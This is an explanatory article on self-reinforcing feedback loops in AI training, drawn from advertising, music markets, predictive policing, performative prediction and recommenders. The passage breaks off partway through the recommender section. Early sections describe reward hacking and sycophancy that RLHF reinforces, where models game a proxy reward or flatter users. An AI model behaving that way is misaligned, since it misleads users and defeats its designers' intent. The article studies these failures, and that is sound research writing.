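# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in AI training, from the 2016 warning to chat assistants trained on user ratings

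## What did the 2016 paper warn about?

A feedback loop in AI training occurs when a system's output changes the data or signal that later shapes the system. Many everyday systems work this way. A video site recommends clips, records which ones people watch, and trains its next recommender on that record. The maker of a chat assistant collects thumbs-up ratings from users and trains the next version to earn more of them. Such loops let a system improve with use. But if a small deviation in one round produces a larger deviation of the same kind in the next, the loop is self-reinforcing, and the system may drift far from what its designer wanted.

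*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains an early warning in the AI safety literature about self-reinforcing feedback loops. The paper, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, surveys research problems related to accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. One section covers reward hacking, where a system finds an easy way to score well on its formal objective while defeating the purpose behind it. The section lists six sources of reward hacking, including feedback loops, which it describes in a four-sentence paragraph. An objective sometimes has a component that "can reinforce itself" until it drowns out or badly distorts what the designer meant the objective to represent.

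### The advertising example

Their example is an algorithm that displays popular advertisements in larger type. The larger type draws more clicks, which make the advertisement look more popular, so the algorithm makes it even more prominent. An advertisement that was briefly popular becomes permanently dominant. The authors cite *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising on the Bing search engine by Bottou, Peters and colleagues.

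Any such loop has four parts. The first is an output, here the size of the type. The second is a world that responds to the output, here the page's readers, who notice large type more readily than small. The third is the signal their response leaves, here the click count. The fourth is an update that turns the signal into the next output, which happens when the algorithm re-estimates each advertisement's popularity and resets the type sizes. The loop needs all four. If the page's designer fixed all type at one size, readers would still click and the algorithm would still count, but yesterday's count would not affect today's.

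An invented example shows how quickly a feedback loop can magnify a chance difference. Two equally useful advertisements, set in type of the same size, each draw about 100 clicks a day. One day, by chance, one of them draws 110. Suppose the algorithm's rule for setting type size widens any lead by half each day. The lead of 10 per cent grows to 15, then 22.5, and after six days it is about 114 per cent, so one advertisement draws more than twice as many clicks as the other. Every click was counted correctly and came from a real reader, but the count, which began as fair evidence about the advertisements, now mostly reflects the algorithm's earlier choices.

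The passage first describes an objective with a self-reinforcing component, but its example places the positive feedback in the "deployment strategy". The example supports the second description, because counting clicks amplifies nothing unless the count also determines the size of an ad's type. To tell whether a reward will create a runaway loop, one therefore has to know both the reward and how the system's output changes the next batch of data.

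### Rewards, proxies and human feedback

To extend the warning from advertisements to chat assistants, we need a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces several of them with a thermostat. The score is called the reward. The thermostat gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "heater on below 70 degrees, off otherwise". Training starts with a more or less random policy and adjusts it to get more reward. When the policy is a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole answer.

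A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. The thermostat barely needs one, because its owner cares about the temperature itself. Clicks are a proxy for usefulness, and sometimes a poor one. Finding a good proxy is even harder for language models. Games come with a natural score, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the behaviour people want from a language model is hard to write down as a single number.

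Developers therefore ask people to compare answers, and use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how those people would score an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert treats OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT as the standard one. OpenAI first used roughly 10,000 examples to teach the model to answer questions at all. It then used human comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the model's reward as it moves away from a reference model, most often the one from which training began.

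The resulting score is still a proxy, and one known way to raise it is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. According to Lambert, preference data can reinforce this tendency when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to being accurate or suitably unsure.

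RLHF becomes a feedback loop, in the sense that matters here, only when developers gather fresh reactions to the new model and train on those. In a single run of the standard recipe, the prompts come from a prepared dataset, and the answer to one prompt does not determine the next. The reward model also stays fixed, so the score for any given answer does not change as the language model does. Amodei and colleagues list something close to this, a reward function trained in advance and then frozen, among their possible defences. The leading chat models now go through many rounds of training, which leaves room for a loop to form. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) warns that outcomes from deployment can enter later training and progressively reinforce exploitative behaviour.

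### Why a loop is a special case of Goodhart's law

The 2016 passage ends by suggesting that feedback loops can be seen as a special case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The best-known version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In both versions, a measure correlates with a goal under ordinary conditions, but the correlation breaks down once someone starts trying to change the measure.

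Amodei and colleagues give an example of Goodhart's law in the paragraph just before the one on feedback loops. A designer notices that an office-cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for the bleach it uses. The robot may then use more than it needs, or simply pour the bleach down the drain. There is no feedback loop here, because pouring away a litre today does not raise the reward for pouring away another tomorrow. The reward is fixed, and it favours the wrong behaviour from the first day.

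With the advertisements, unlike with the robot, the correlation breaks because the objective amplifies part of itself, which is what the word "special" refers to. Clicks were a reasonable guide to usefulness when the type sizes were equal, but the system's own output then made them unreliable. If both systems started again, the advertising system might well put a different advertisement on top, because what it amplified was an accident, while the robot would discover the drain again. The repairs also differ. The robot's designer has to find another measure, such as the state of the floor, while the advertising engineer may be able to keep using clicks and change only what clicks are allowed to influence.

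General accounts of Goodhart's law do not depend on such a return path. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists at least four mechanisms, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant. In "regressional" Goodhart, the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will end up with some tall players who cannot play, but drafting them does not make height a worse guide to the next year's candidates. In "extremal" Goodhart, hard optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated.

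El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how likely the two are to disagree by a very large amount. Long tails favour the harmful form. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the simplifying assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and find that this does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. These results are not about loops, but they suggest why loops deserve attention. In the advertising example, the system enlarges the discrepancy every round, and so might turn a tolerable proxy into a harmful one.

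A decline over the course of training is weak evidence of a feedback loop unless someone can also show that the reward signal changed, because a fixed reward can produce the same pattern. In what Lambert calls over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues shows part of this. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train a language model. At about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used in training stopped carrying over to the other. Neither reward model had changed in response to the language model.

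Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives emerge from general causes that make the right objective hard to choose, and that research on those causes may help more than fixing each case separately. This is their reply to the objection that all these cases come down to designers choosing badly, and that the remedy is to choose better. The reply seems particularly apt for feedback loops, because an engineer who tested the click measure before launch, when all the type was the same size, would have found it sound.

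### Four statements to hold against later cases

The authors were setting a research agenda and did not offer the passage as a forecast. Still, together with the remarks that follow it, it yields four statements that later cases can bear out or contradict:

- A component of the objective reinforces itself. For this to hold, some part of the signal must grow because of the system's own earlier output. A bad result is not enough, since the bleach robot produces one too.
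- The reinforced component drowns out the designer's intent. A loop may exist and stay small, so it also has to be true that the clicks or ratings no longer track what they were there to measure.
- The failure can go unnoticed inside a larger system.
- The problem becomes more severe with more complicated reward functions and with agents that act over longer timescales.

The 2016 paper makes its claims about problems going unnoticed and growing more severe in its general discussion of reward hacking, which covers all six sources. It says only that the problems "may" grow more severe. If a complicated system failed unnoticed because its fixed reward was wrong, that would support the claims about reward hacking but would tell us little about feedback loops.

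In the same discussion, the authors thought that such problems might not arise at all in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that developers could correct them along the way without much harm. In their advertising example, engineers can catch an obviously broken loop in testing, or replace the system when its results are bad, and the company loses some revenue for a while. Loops that build up gradually are harder to detect, as *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, warns. Managers of an advertising business also watch revenue anyway, and it should fall, sooner or later, when useless advertisements crowd out useful ones. The same reassurance applies to other systems only to the extent that they have a comparable measure that the loop does not itself inflate.

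## Which feedback loops did engineers already know?

The 2016 passage on feedback loops condensed what engineers had already learned from running commercial systems. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge earlier research on loops in machine learning systems, "particularly ad placement", and cite two papers. One is the Bing study by Bottou and colleagues, which appears twice in their reference list, in its 2012 version and as a 2013 journal article. The other is a 2014 workshop paper from Google by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, which counted hidden feedback loops among the risks that make learning systems expensive to maintain. They published an extended version in 2015.

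### Three loops in an advertising auction

Bing's system places some advertisements in the main column of a results page, where users are more likely to notice them, and others in a sidebar. It runs an auction each time a user visits. A statistical model estimates the probability that the user will click on each advertisement in each position, and the system multiplies this estimate by the advertiser's bid to get a score. An advertiser who bids $2 for a click, with an estimated probability of 5 per cent, scores the same as one who bids $1 with a probability of 10 per cent. The system then picks the layout with the highest total score. Users' decisions to click or not become training data for the model's later estimates.

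Unlike an algorithm that simply enlarges popular advertisements, the model makes a separate estimate for each position, which helps distinguish an advertisement's appeal from the effect of a prominent place. But users cannot click on advertisements the system does not show, so the model's earlier estimates still affect what it can learn next.

Bottou and colleagues describe two more loops around the same auction. In the first, too many irrelevant advertisements can teach users to ignore advertisements or drive them to a competing site. In the second, advertisers change their bids based on what their clicks cost and earned. Although the search engine serves thousands of pages a second, each page only slightly changes the satisfaction of one user and a few advertisers, so the effects take a few weeks to become measurable.

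Revenue is therefore a less reliable warning sign than the 2016 paper's remark about advertising losses might suggest. A change to the auction can easily raise revenue for a while even as it harms users and advertisers, so the Bing team recommends also tracking other measures, such as how relevant human judges find the advertisements.

The system's own logs can also be misleading. In three hours of Bing data, the team compared two groups of 2,000 pages. Users clicked on the second advertisement 6.2 per cent of the time where the model had given the top one a low chance of a click, and 7.5 per cent of the time where it had given the top one a high chance, as if a strong top advertisement helped the one below it. But when the team also divided the pages by the model's estimate for the second advertisement, the relation reversed. Clicks on the second advertisement now fell as the top one's estimate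 rose, from 5.1 to 4.8 per cent in one half and from 18.1 to 15.6 per cent in the other. The likeliest explanation is that people who are searching for something to buy click more on everything. The model's scores and the users' clicks had a common cause, so the team could not tell from the log alone what would happen if the system chose differently. To address this, they added some randomness to the auction and reweighted the results.

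None of the team's experiments tracks an advertisement from a lucky burst of clicks to permanent dominance. The team also works out its method for long-term effects only for advertisers' reactions, and leaves users' reactions to future experiments. The study is good evidence that a large commercial system contained such loops and that its engineers worried about them, but weak evidence that the loops grew unchecked.

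### Direct and hidden loops

The Google engineers treated feedback loops as a maintenance problem. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of "technical debt" in 1992 to describe the extra work that building software quickly creates in the long term. In their 2015 paper, Sculley and colleagues argue that feedback loops create a debt of their own, because engineers struggle to predict a model's behavior before release if releasing it will change the data.

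In a direct loop, a model influences which data it is later trained on. Bing's click model is an example. The theoretically correct treatment is a bandit algorithm, which sometimes tries an option that looks less promising to learn about it. But engineers commonly use standard supervised learning, which fits a model to whatever examples the log contains. Sculley and colleagues explain that bandit algorithms do not necessarily scale to the number of options in a real product. Engineers could therefore have a practical reason to accept a loop they knew about.

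In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. Suppose one system chooses which products to show on a web page and another chooses which reviews to show beside them. If the first improves, users may click more or less on the reviews, which changes the second system's data even though nobody has modified that system. The two systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues imagine two investment firms, each with a model that predicts the stock market. An improvement or a bug in one model may change how the other firm bids and buys, and no engineer at either firm can see the whole loop.

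Hidden loops can also arise inside one company when a team writes its model's predictions to a shared file and another team, without telling anyone, starts using them as an input. The paper calls such users "undeclared consumers". It does not claim that every such loop amplifies itself, and some presumably settle down or cancel out. In all of them, the people responsible for a model may not know that the loop exists.

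A short test can miss either kind of loop if engineers update the model infrequently. If a company retrains a model once a month and tests it for two weeks, the test ends before the model is retrained on any of the data it generated.

A longer test may not be enough to isolate a feedback loop. Engineers usually compare two versions of a system by showing each to a random half of the users. If both versions then train on the pooled clicks, the loop affects both groups, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Bottou and colleagues had a related problem at Bing, where each auction involves several advertisers. They thought it was probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at the same time.

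### The same market, eight times over

To isolate a loop, an experimenter needs several separate copies of the whole thing, including the record that feeds back. Ten years before the 2016 warning, the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built such copies on a website called Music Lab, which offered 48 songs by unknown bands. They reported the work in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Over two experiments, 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, chose songs to listen to, rated them, and could download any they liked.

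The site assigned each new participant at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site divided the social influence group at random among eight "worlds". All songs started with zero downloads in every world, and participants saw only the counts from their own world.

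The two experiments differed in how prominently the site presented the download counts. In the first, it showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, it listed them in a single column, and in the social influence worlds it put the most downloaded songs at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight influence worlds than in the independent group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. Which songs were popular also varied from world to world. A song's share of downloads differed more between two influence worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still had some influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was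 possible.

Parallel worlds are the cleanest test for self-reinforcement because each one restarts the same market. If merit decides the winners, they should be roughly the same in every world. The same holds if a fixed but wrong measure decides them, like the cleaning robot's reward for using bleach. If the market amplifies accidents, the winners should differ between worlds, as they did here.

However, agreement between the worlds would not have ruled out a loop, because a loop might enlarge a song's small real advantage in every world. The independent condition guards against this problem because it shows how large that advantage is when nobody sees the counts.

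The experiment involved no machine learning, but the second version of the site sorted songs by past downloads. This is about the simplest way to rank by popularity, and it closely resembles the algorithm that sets popular advertisements in larger type. Because of this sorting, the stronger effect in that version has two possible causes. Participants may have followed the high download counts, or they may have started at the top of the list. The distinction matters to engineers because a company can hide its counts and still rank by them.

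Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, later tested whether the counts could mislead people. They inverted the true popularity of the songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking did not become real for the market as a whole.

### Patrols and crime records

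Predictive policing has the same feedback loop, with higher stakes. A police force trains a model on recorded crime and sends patrols where the model predicts crime will occur. The patrols record the crimes they see, and the force adds these records to the training data. As a result, the force keeps sending patrols to areas where officers have already recorded crime.

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, and a patrol in either would record ten offences a day. By chance, past records show 51 offences in the first and 49 in the second. The police force has one patrol and sends it each day to the district with more recorded crime. After 30 days, the records show 351 offences in the first district and still 49 in the second. Because the patrol never goes to the second district, the force would not find out even if that district had twice as much crime.

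In reality, residents report crimes too. If they report five a day in each district, the totals after 30 days are 501 and 199. The gap is proportionally smaller, but the patrol has still not visited the second district. Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They prove that the loop can send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate, and link the severity of the problem to the difference in crime rates between areas. Residents' reports weaken the effect but cannot remove it entirely unless the force also changes which data it gives the model.

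An earlier study examined PredPol, a commercial product. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that PredPol reinforced existing inequities by marking predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. Their 2016 study was a simulation. Such work uses real police records but simulates the patrols that would follow the predictions and the arrests those patrols would make. Ensign and colleagues also demonstrate the runaway loop in a model. The two studies make a strong case that a police force would create a feedback loop if it followed the software's predictions and retrained the software on the results, but they do not measure how far this happened in any actual force.

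The policing case also combines two faults that are easy to confuse, skewed records and a feedback loop. If officers have patrolled some neighbourhoods too heavily for years, the records are skewed before anyone trains a model. A police force that trained a model once on those records would get unfair predictions, but they would grow more unfair only if the force added the new arrests to the training data and retrained the model.

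The handbook chapter also describes automated hiring tools, such as Amazon's, as runaway loops, but the same distinction applies to them. A tool that learns from a company's past hires may copy old prejudices from its first day. It creates a self-reinforcing loop only when the company retrains it on the people it helped to select.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the advertising, policing and hiring cases, the system learns only from outcomes that its own decisions allowed someone to observe. An advertisement that never appears gets no clicks, a rejected applicant never does the job, and a district without patrols yields no arrests. As a result, some mistakes last much longer than others. If Bing's model overrates an advertisement, the system shows it, users ignore it, and the estimate should come down. If the model underrates one badly enough, the system does not show it and gets no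 evidence to correct the estimate. A police force that counts total offences does not correct its overestimates either, because a patrol will find some crime almost anywhere and add it to the total.

The feedback loop in Music Lab was milder. Participants could play any of the 48 songs regardless of its download count, which may be why the best songs rarely did badly. Residents' reports play a similar role in policing by adding evidence from places where the model did not direct patrols. Whether this evidence keeps a loop in check depends on how much there is and how strongly the system responds to its own record.

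## When does feedback amplify, and when does it settle?

The loop gain measures how strongly a system responds to its own record. It is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small deviation. The deviation grows if the gain is above one and fades if it is below one. For instance, an algorithm that widens any advertisement's lead by half each day has a gain of 1.5.

### Two advertisements on one page

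Suppose two advertisements share a page. Ad A fills a share x of the space and ad B fills the rest. An ad's clicks equal its exposure times its quality, the chance that a reader who sees it will click. After each round, the site raises both click counts to a power k and divides the space in proportion to the results. If k is 1, an ad with twice as many clicks as the other gets twice as much space. If k is 2, it gets four times as much, and if k is 0.5, about 1.4 times as much.

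The calculation is easiest in odds. A share of 55 per cent means odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22. The ratio of A's clicks to B's is A's odds multiplied by the ratio of their qualities, and raising this to the power k gives the odds for the next round. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

logit(x′) = k[logit(x) + d]

Here x′ is A's share in the next round, logit(x) is the natural logarithm of A's odds, and d is the logarithm of the quality ratio. The logit is zero when the ads split the page evenly, positive when A leads and negative when B leads.

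If the two ads are equally good, d is zero and each round multiplies the logit by k, so k is the loop gain. The table shows how a chance lead of 55 per cent for A changes from round to round.

| Round | A's share at k = 0.5 | A's share at k = 1 | A's share at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 55.0% | 66.3% |
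| 4 | 50.3% | 55.0% | 73.4% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 55.0% | 82.1% |

The three columns have the same ads and readers and differ only in how the site reacts to clicks. After ten rounds at k = 1.5, B has almost disappeared.

The same algebra applies beyond page space. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, consider a user whose interest in an item changes each time a recommender shows it. In their simplest model, each showing multiplies the interest by a fixed factor and adds a constant. If the factor is larger than one, the interest runs away to an extreme.

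### Why a stable loop still exaggerates

A loop with a gain below one can still distort the result. Suppose A is 10 per cent better than B, so d is about 0.095. A's log-odds settle at kd/(1 − k). At k = 0.5, A ends up with about 52 per cent of the space, which is also the share of clicks it would get if both ads always had equal space. At k = 0.9, it ends up with about 70 per cent, more than twice its rival's space, despite being only slightly better.

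This happens because the loop adds A's advantage again in every round, while the effect of earlier rounds fades only slowly. Starting from an even split, one round at k = 0.9 raises A to 52.1 per cent. Over many rounds, the total shift in log-odds grows to 1/(1 − k) times the shift from the first round, or ten times as large.

Errors build up in the same way. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) is a mathematical study of several models that affect each other's data. It proves that if each round of retraining multiplies deviations by a factor α below 1 but adds an error of up to η, the lasting error can be as large as η/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, that is ten times the largest error a single round can add.

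At a gain of exactly one, A's advantage accumulates without fading. If A is 10 per cent better and the ads start even, A has 99 per cent of the page after 50 rounds. At a gain above one, the better ad can lose. With the same 10 per cent advantage and a gain of k = 1.5, A's tipping point is near 43 per cent of the page. If bad luck puts A below that share at the start, B takes the whole page.

Economic models of markets show the same three outcomes. The model in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) builds on one that earlier researchers used to reproduce the Music Lab song market. A shopper's next purchase depends on each product's quality, the visibility of its position, and its market share raised to a power r. With fixed positions and r below one, the market settles at the same shares regardless of early luck, and no product has a monopoly.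 With r above one, one product usually takes the whole market, and early events help determine which.

In the borderline case, r = 1, the outcome is predictable but extreme. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2015), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, prove that if a site gives the best products the best positions, the highest-quality product ends up with a monopoly. They see this as a point in favour of social influence, because the market becomes efficient and the winner deserves to win. But a product that is almost as good disappears. Whether the loop has drowned out the designer's intent depends on whether the designer wanted the best product or a fair spread of good ones.

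### When clicks arrive by chance

The calculation for the two ads involves no chance after the first round, but real clicks arrive one at a time. The standard model for the borderline case is then Pólya's urn, described in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007). The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. If red balls stand for clicks on ad A and black balls for clicks on ad B, the next click goes to A with a probability equal to A's share of the clicks so far.

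The share of red balls settles, but at a random value. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one colour ends with more than 90 per cent. The first draw moves the red share from a half to either two thirds or one third, while the thousandth moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. On average a draw leaves the share unchanged, so an early lead tends neither to shrink nor to grow, which economists call "lock-in". Luck matters less when there are more balls at the start. With 100 of each colour, the final share falls between 43 and 57 per cent about 95 per cent of the time.

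The share settles only because the record of clicks keeps growing. If the site set each day's exposure from the previous day's 100 clicks alone, the share would wander until one ad received no clicks.

Mathematicians have also studied urns in which the chance of drawing a colour depends on a power of the number of its balls. If the power is above one, one colour eventually receives every new ball (*Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback*, 2018). If it is below one, the numbers of balls of each colour tend towards equality. The change is not entirely abrupt, as *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes a series of intermediate states near a power of one.

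Adding even a few balls of the other colour changes the long-run result. In a variant by Bernard Friedman, each draw also adds some balls of the colour that was not drawn. The red share then always tends to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. But at 1,000 to one, the expected lead, as a share of all the balls, halves only when the number of draws grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰, which will never happen in practice. At nine to one, it halves each time the number of draws grows 32-fold. A proof that a loop settles is therefore of little practical use without an estimate of how long it takes.

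### When a model retrains on data it has changed

The site with two ads adjusts a single number, but a machine-learning model can have billions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out a comparable condition for such models. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

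Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results once the model is in use. In each round, the bank collects data from D(θ), finds the parameters with the lowest average loss (a measure of error) on that data, and switches to the new model. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

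εβ/γ < 1

The three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data distribution shifts by at most ε. The measure of the shift is the "earth mover's distance", which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. Training follows the slope of the loss to decide which way to adjust the parameters, and β limits how much that slope can change when the data or the parameters change.
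- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or its minimum curvature. If the loss is shaped like a steep bowl, a slight tilt barely moves the lowest point. In a shallow bowl, the same tilt moves it a long way.

A change of one unit in the model shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the slope by at most εβ, which moves the next model by at most εβ/γ. The loop gain is therefore at most εβ/γ. If this limit is 0.5, ten rounds bring the model at least a thousand times closer to the stable one.

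This is only an upper limit, so a value above one does not prove that a particular system will fail to settle. Perdomo and colleagues construct cases that do fail, and *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no better general guarantee is possible under the same assumptions. But many systems behave better than the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank using 18,357 real credit records. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy, and the bank retrained its model. The model settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. When the bank took only one small training step per round, none of the values of ε met the theoretical condition for that method, but the model still converged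 for the small ones.

The condition also doesn't account for the direction of the feedback, because ε measures only how far the data move. In a simplified version of the simulation with a large ε, the model swung back and forth, presumably because the applicants' adjustments kept undoing what it had learned. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a similar example, in which a navigation app recommends a quiet road and so many drivers take it that it becomes congested. These loops can be unstable, but each deviation leads to one in the opposite direction. The 2016 warning was about loops in which a deviation leads to further deviation in the same direction, as with the bank's interest rates.

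Retraining can exaggerate an initial bias even when it converges. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 60 per cent of the time if the forecast had no effect, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50 raises the true chance by 0.3 of a point. A forecaster who starts at 60 per cent observes 63 per cent heads, raises the forecast to 63, then observes 63.9, and eventually settles at 64.3. Comparing the final forecast with the results would reveal no error, even though the forecasts themselves added 4.3 points to the true chance.

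A forecaster trying to minimise squared error would go further and forecast 75 per cent. The true chance would then be only 67.5 per cent, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the inaccurate forecast adds.

### How far the condition reaches

Neural networks violate the assumption of strong convexity because their loss, as a function of the parameters, can have many separate valleys. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by assuming that the data respond to the model's predictions rather than its parameters. The loss then has to be convex only in the predictions, as common losses such as squared error are. They prove that retraining a neural network brings it at least close to a stable model, but the proof requires a stricter limit on how the data can shift.

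Khorsandi and colleagues use a related framework and find that training on the average of the last two rounds' data raises the limit from 1 to about 1.155. In the model with two equally good ads, this averaging would slow the growth at k = 1.5 but not stop it, because both rounds favour the same ad.

The sensitivity assumption is often harder to satisfy. It requires that a small change in the model produce only a small change in the data, and the assumption fails wherever people act on a cut-off. If a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets help.

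*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this assumption by letting an institution choose at random among its past models. This random mixture is approximately stable, however the data respond, if the training method's average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, as it does for some common forms of gradient descent. Stable here means that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data that the mixture produced. A later paper by Farina and Perdomo, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), greatly reduces the number of models the institution has to try. This matters because a large platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

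However, a model can be stable in this sense, meaning that retraining gives no reason to change it, without doing what its designer wanted. An ad that fills the whole page at k = 1.5 is stable too, and if it loses a little space, it regains that space in the next round. When Farina and Perdomo write that common algorithms prevent "runaway feedback loops", they mean that developers do not have to keep retraining to catch up with shifting data. A system that had already settled on the wrong winner would meet their definition of stability.

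There is also little evidence on how large the gain is in real systems. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that deployed a series of real models to map how the data change in response. Most experiments combine a real dataset with an invented response, as the credit simulation did. Users may also take months or years to adapt to a model, whereas the basic theory assumes they finish before the next round of training.

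### Three tests for a self-reinforcing loop

Engineers who cannot calculate a system's gain can still look for its effects. They should first ask whether the output changes the signal used in the next update. It does on the page with two ads, because an ad with more space gets more clicks.

If the output does change the signal, an engineer can check whether this feedback is causing the growth by freezing the signal, which means running the updates with the same click counts every time. With equal ads and k = 1.5, A's share of the page then moves from 55 to 57.5 per cent and stays there, instead of climbing to 82 per cent in five rounds. If the growth continues, it has some other cause, such as a model that is still learning to exploit a fixed reward. This test can detect feedback, but it cannot show that the gain is above one. When A is 10 per cent better and k is 0.9, freezing the signal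 after an even start stops A at 52.1 per cent, but without the freeze the loop would still have settled at 70 per cent. The engineer also has to run the test early, because A stops growing once it has nearly the whole page.

The remaining test is whether runs that differ only by chance end far apart, as the Music Lab worlds did. With equal ads and k = 1.5, starting shares of 51 and 49 per cent lead to opposite monopolies, while at k = 0.9 every start leads to the same result. Pólya's urn also produces very different endings, but the gap between two runs soon stops widening because the urn only preserves early chance differences. In a self-reinforcing loop, the gap keeps growing until one side has almost everything.

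Runs can agree, however, even when there is a loop. If an ad that is 10 per cent better starts near an even split at k = 1.5, every run begins above the tipping point, so small chance differences would never reveal the loop. To find it, an experimenter would have to give the weaker ad a large head start and see whether it keeps its lead.

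## Did recommender systems bear out the warning?

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees on a site, can form the same kind of loop as the 2016 paper's advertising algorithm. Critics often conflate the claim that recommenders narrow what people see with the claim that they change what people believe or want. These claims are different because a person can watch one-sided videos for a year without changing their opinions.

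The difference also affects how engineers can fix the problem. If a recommender only narrows what users see, the flaw is in the click record, and engineers may be able to correct it by collecting better data. But if the recommender changes users' tastes, even a perfect record of what they currently want will partly reflect what the system has already shown them.

Simulations show that either kind of loop could keep strengthening itself under certain assumptions. Field experiments have found that feeds change what people see and sometimes shift their political views a little, but none has shown a recommender amplifying its own effect round after round.

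### A model in which interests run away

Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish a "filter bubble," in which a recommender selects limited content, from an "echo chamber," in which repeated exposure to an item strengthens or weakens a user's interest in it. Their model represents that interest as a number for each item, positive if the user likes the item and negative if not.

In their basic simulation, the recommender picks five items at a time from a pool of 100. The user clicks on an item half the time if their interest in it is 0, 73 per cent of the time if it is 1, and 88 per cent of the time if it is 2. For an item that reinforces itself, a click raises the user's interest by a small amount, and showing the item without getting a click lowers it by the same amount.

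This rule amplifies small differences. With a step of 0.01, the largest in the simulations, an interest of 1 rises by an average of about 0.005 per showing, because clicks outnumber non-clicks by 73 to 27. An interest of −1 falls by the same amount. Near zero, each showing multiplies the interest by about 1.005 on average. This loop gain is barely above one, but it doubles the interest after about 140 showings.

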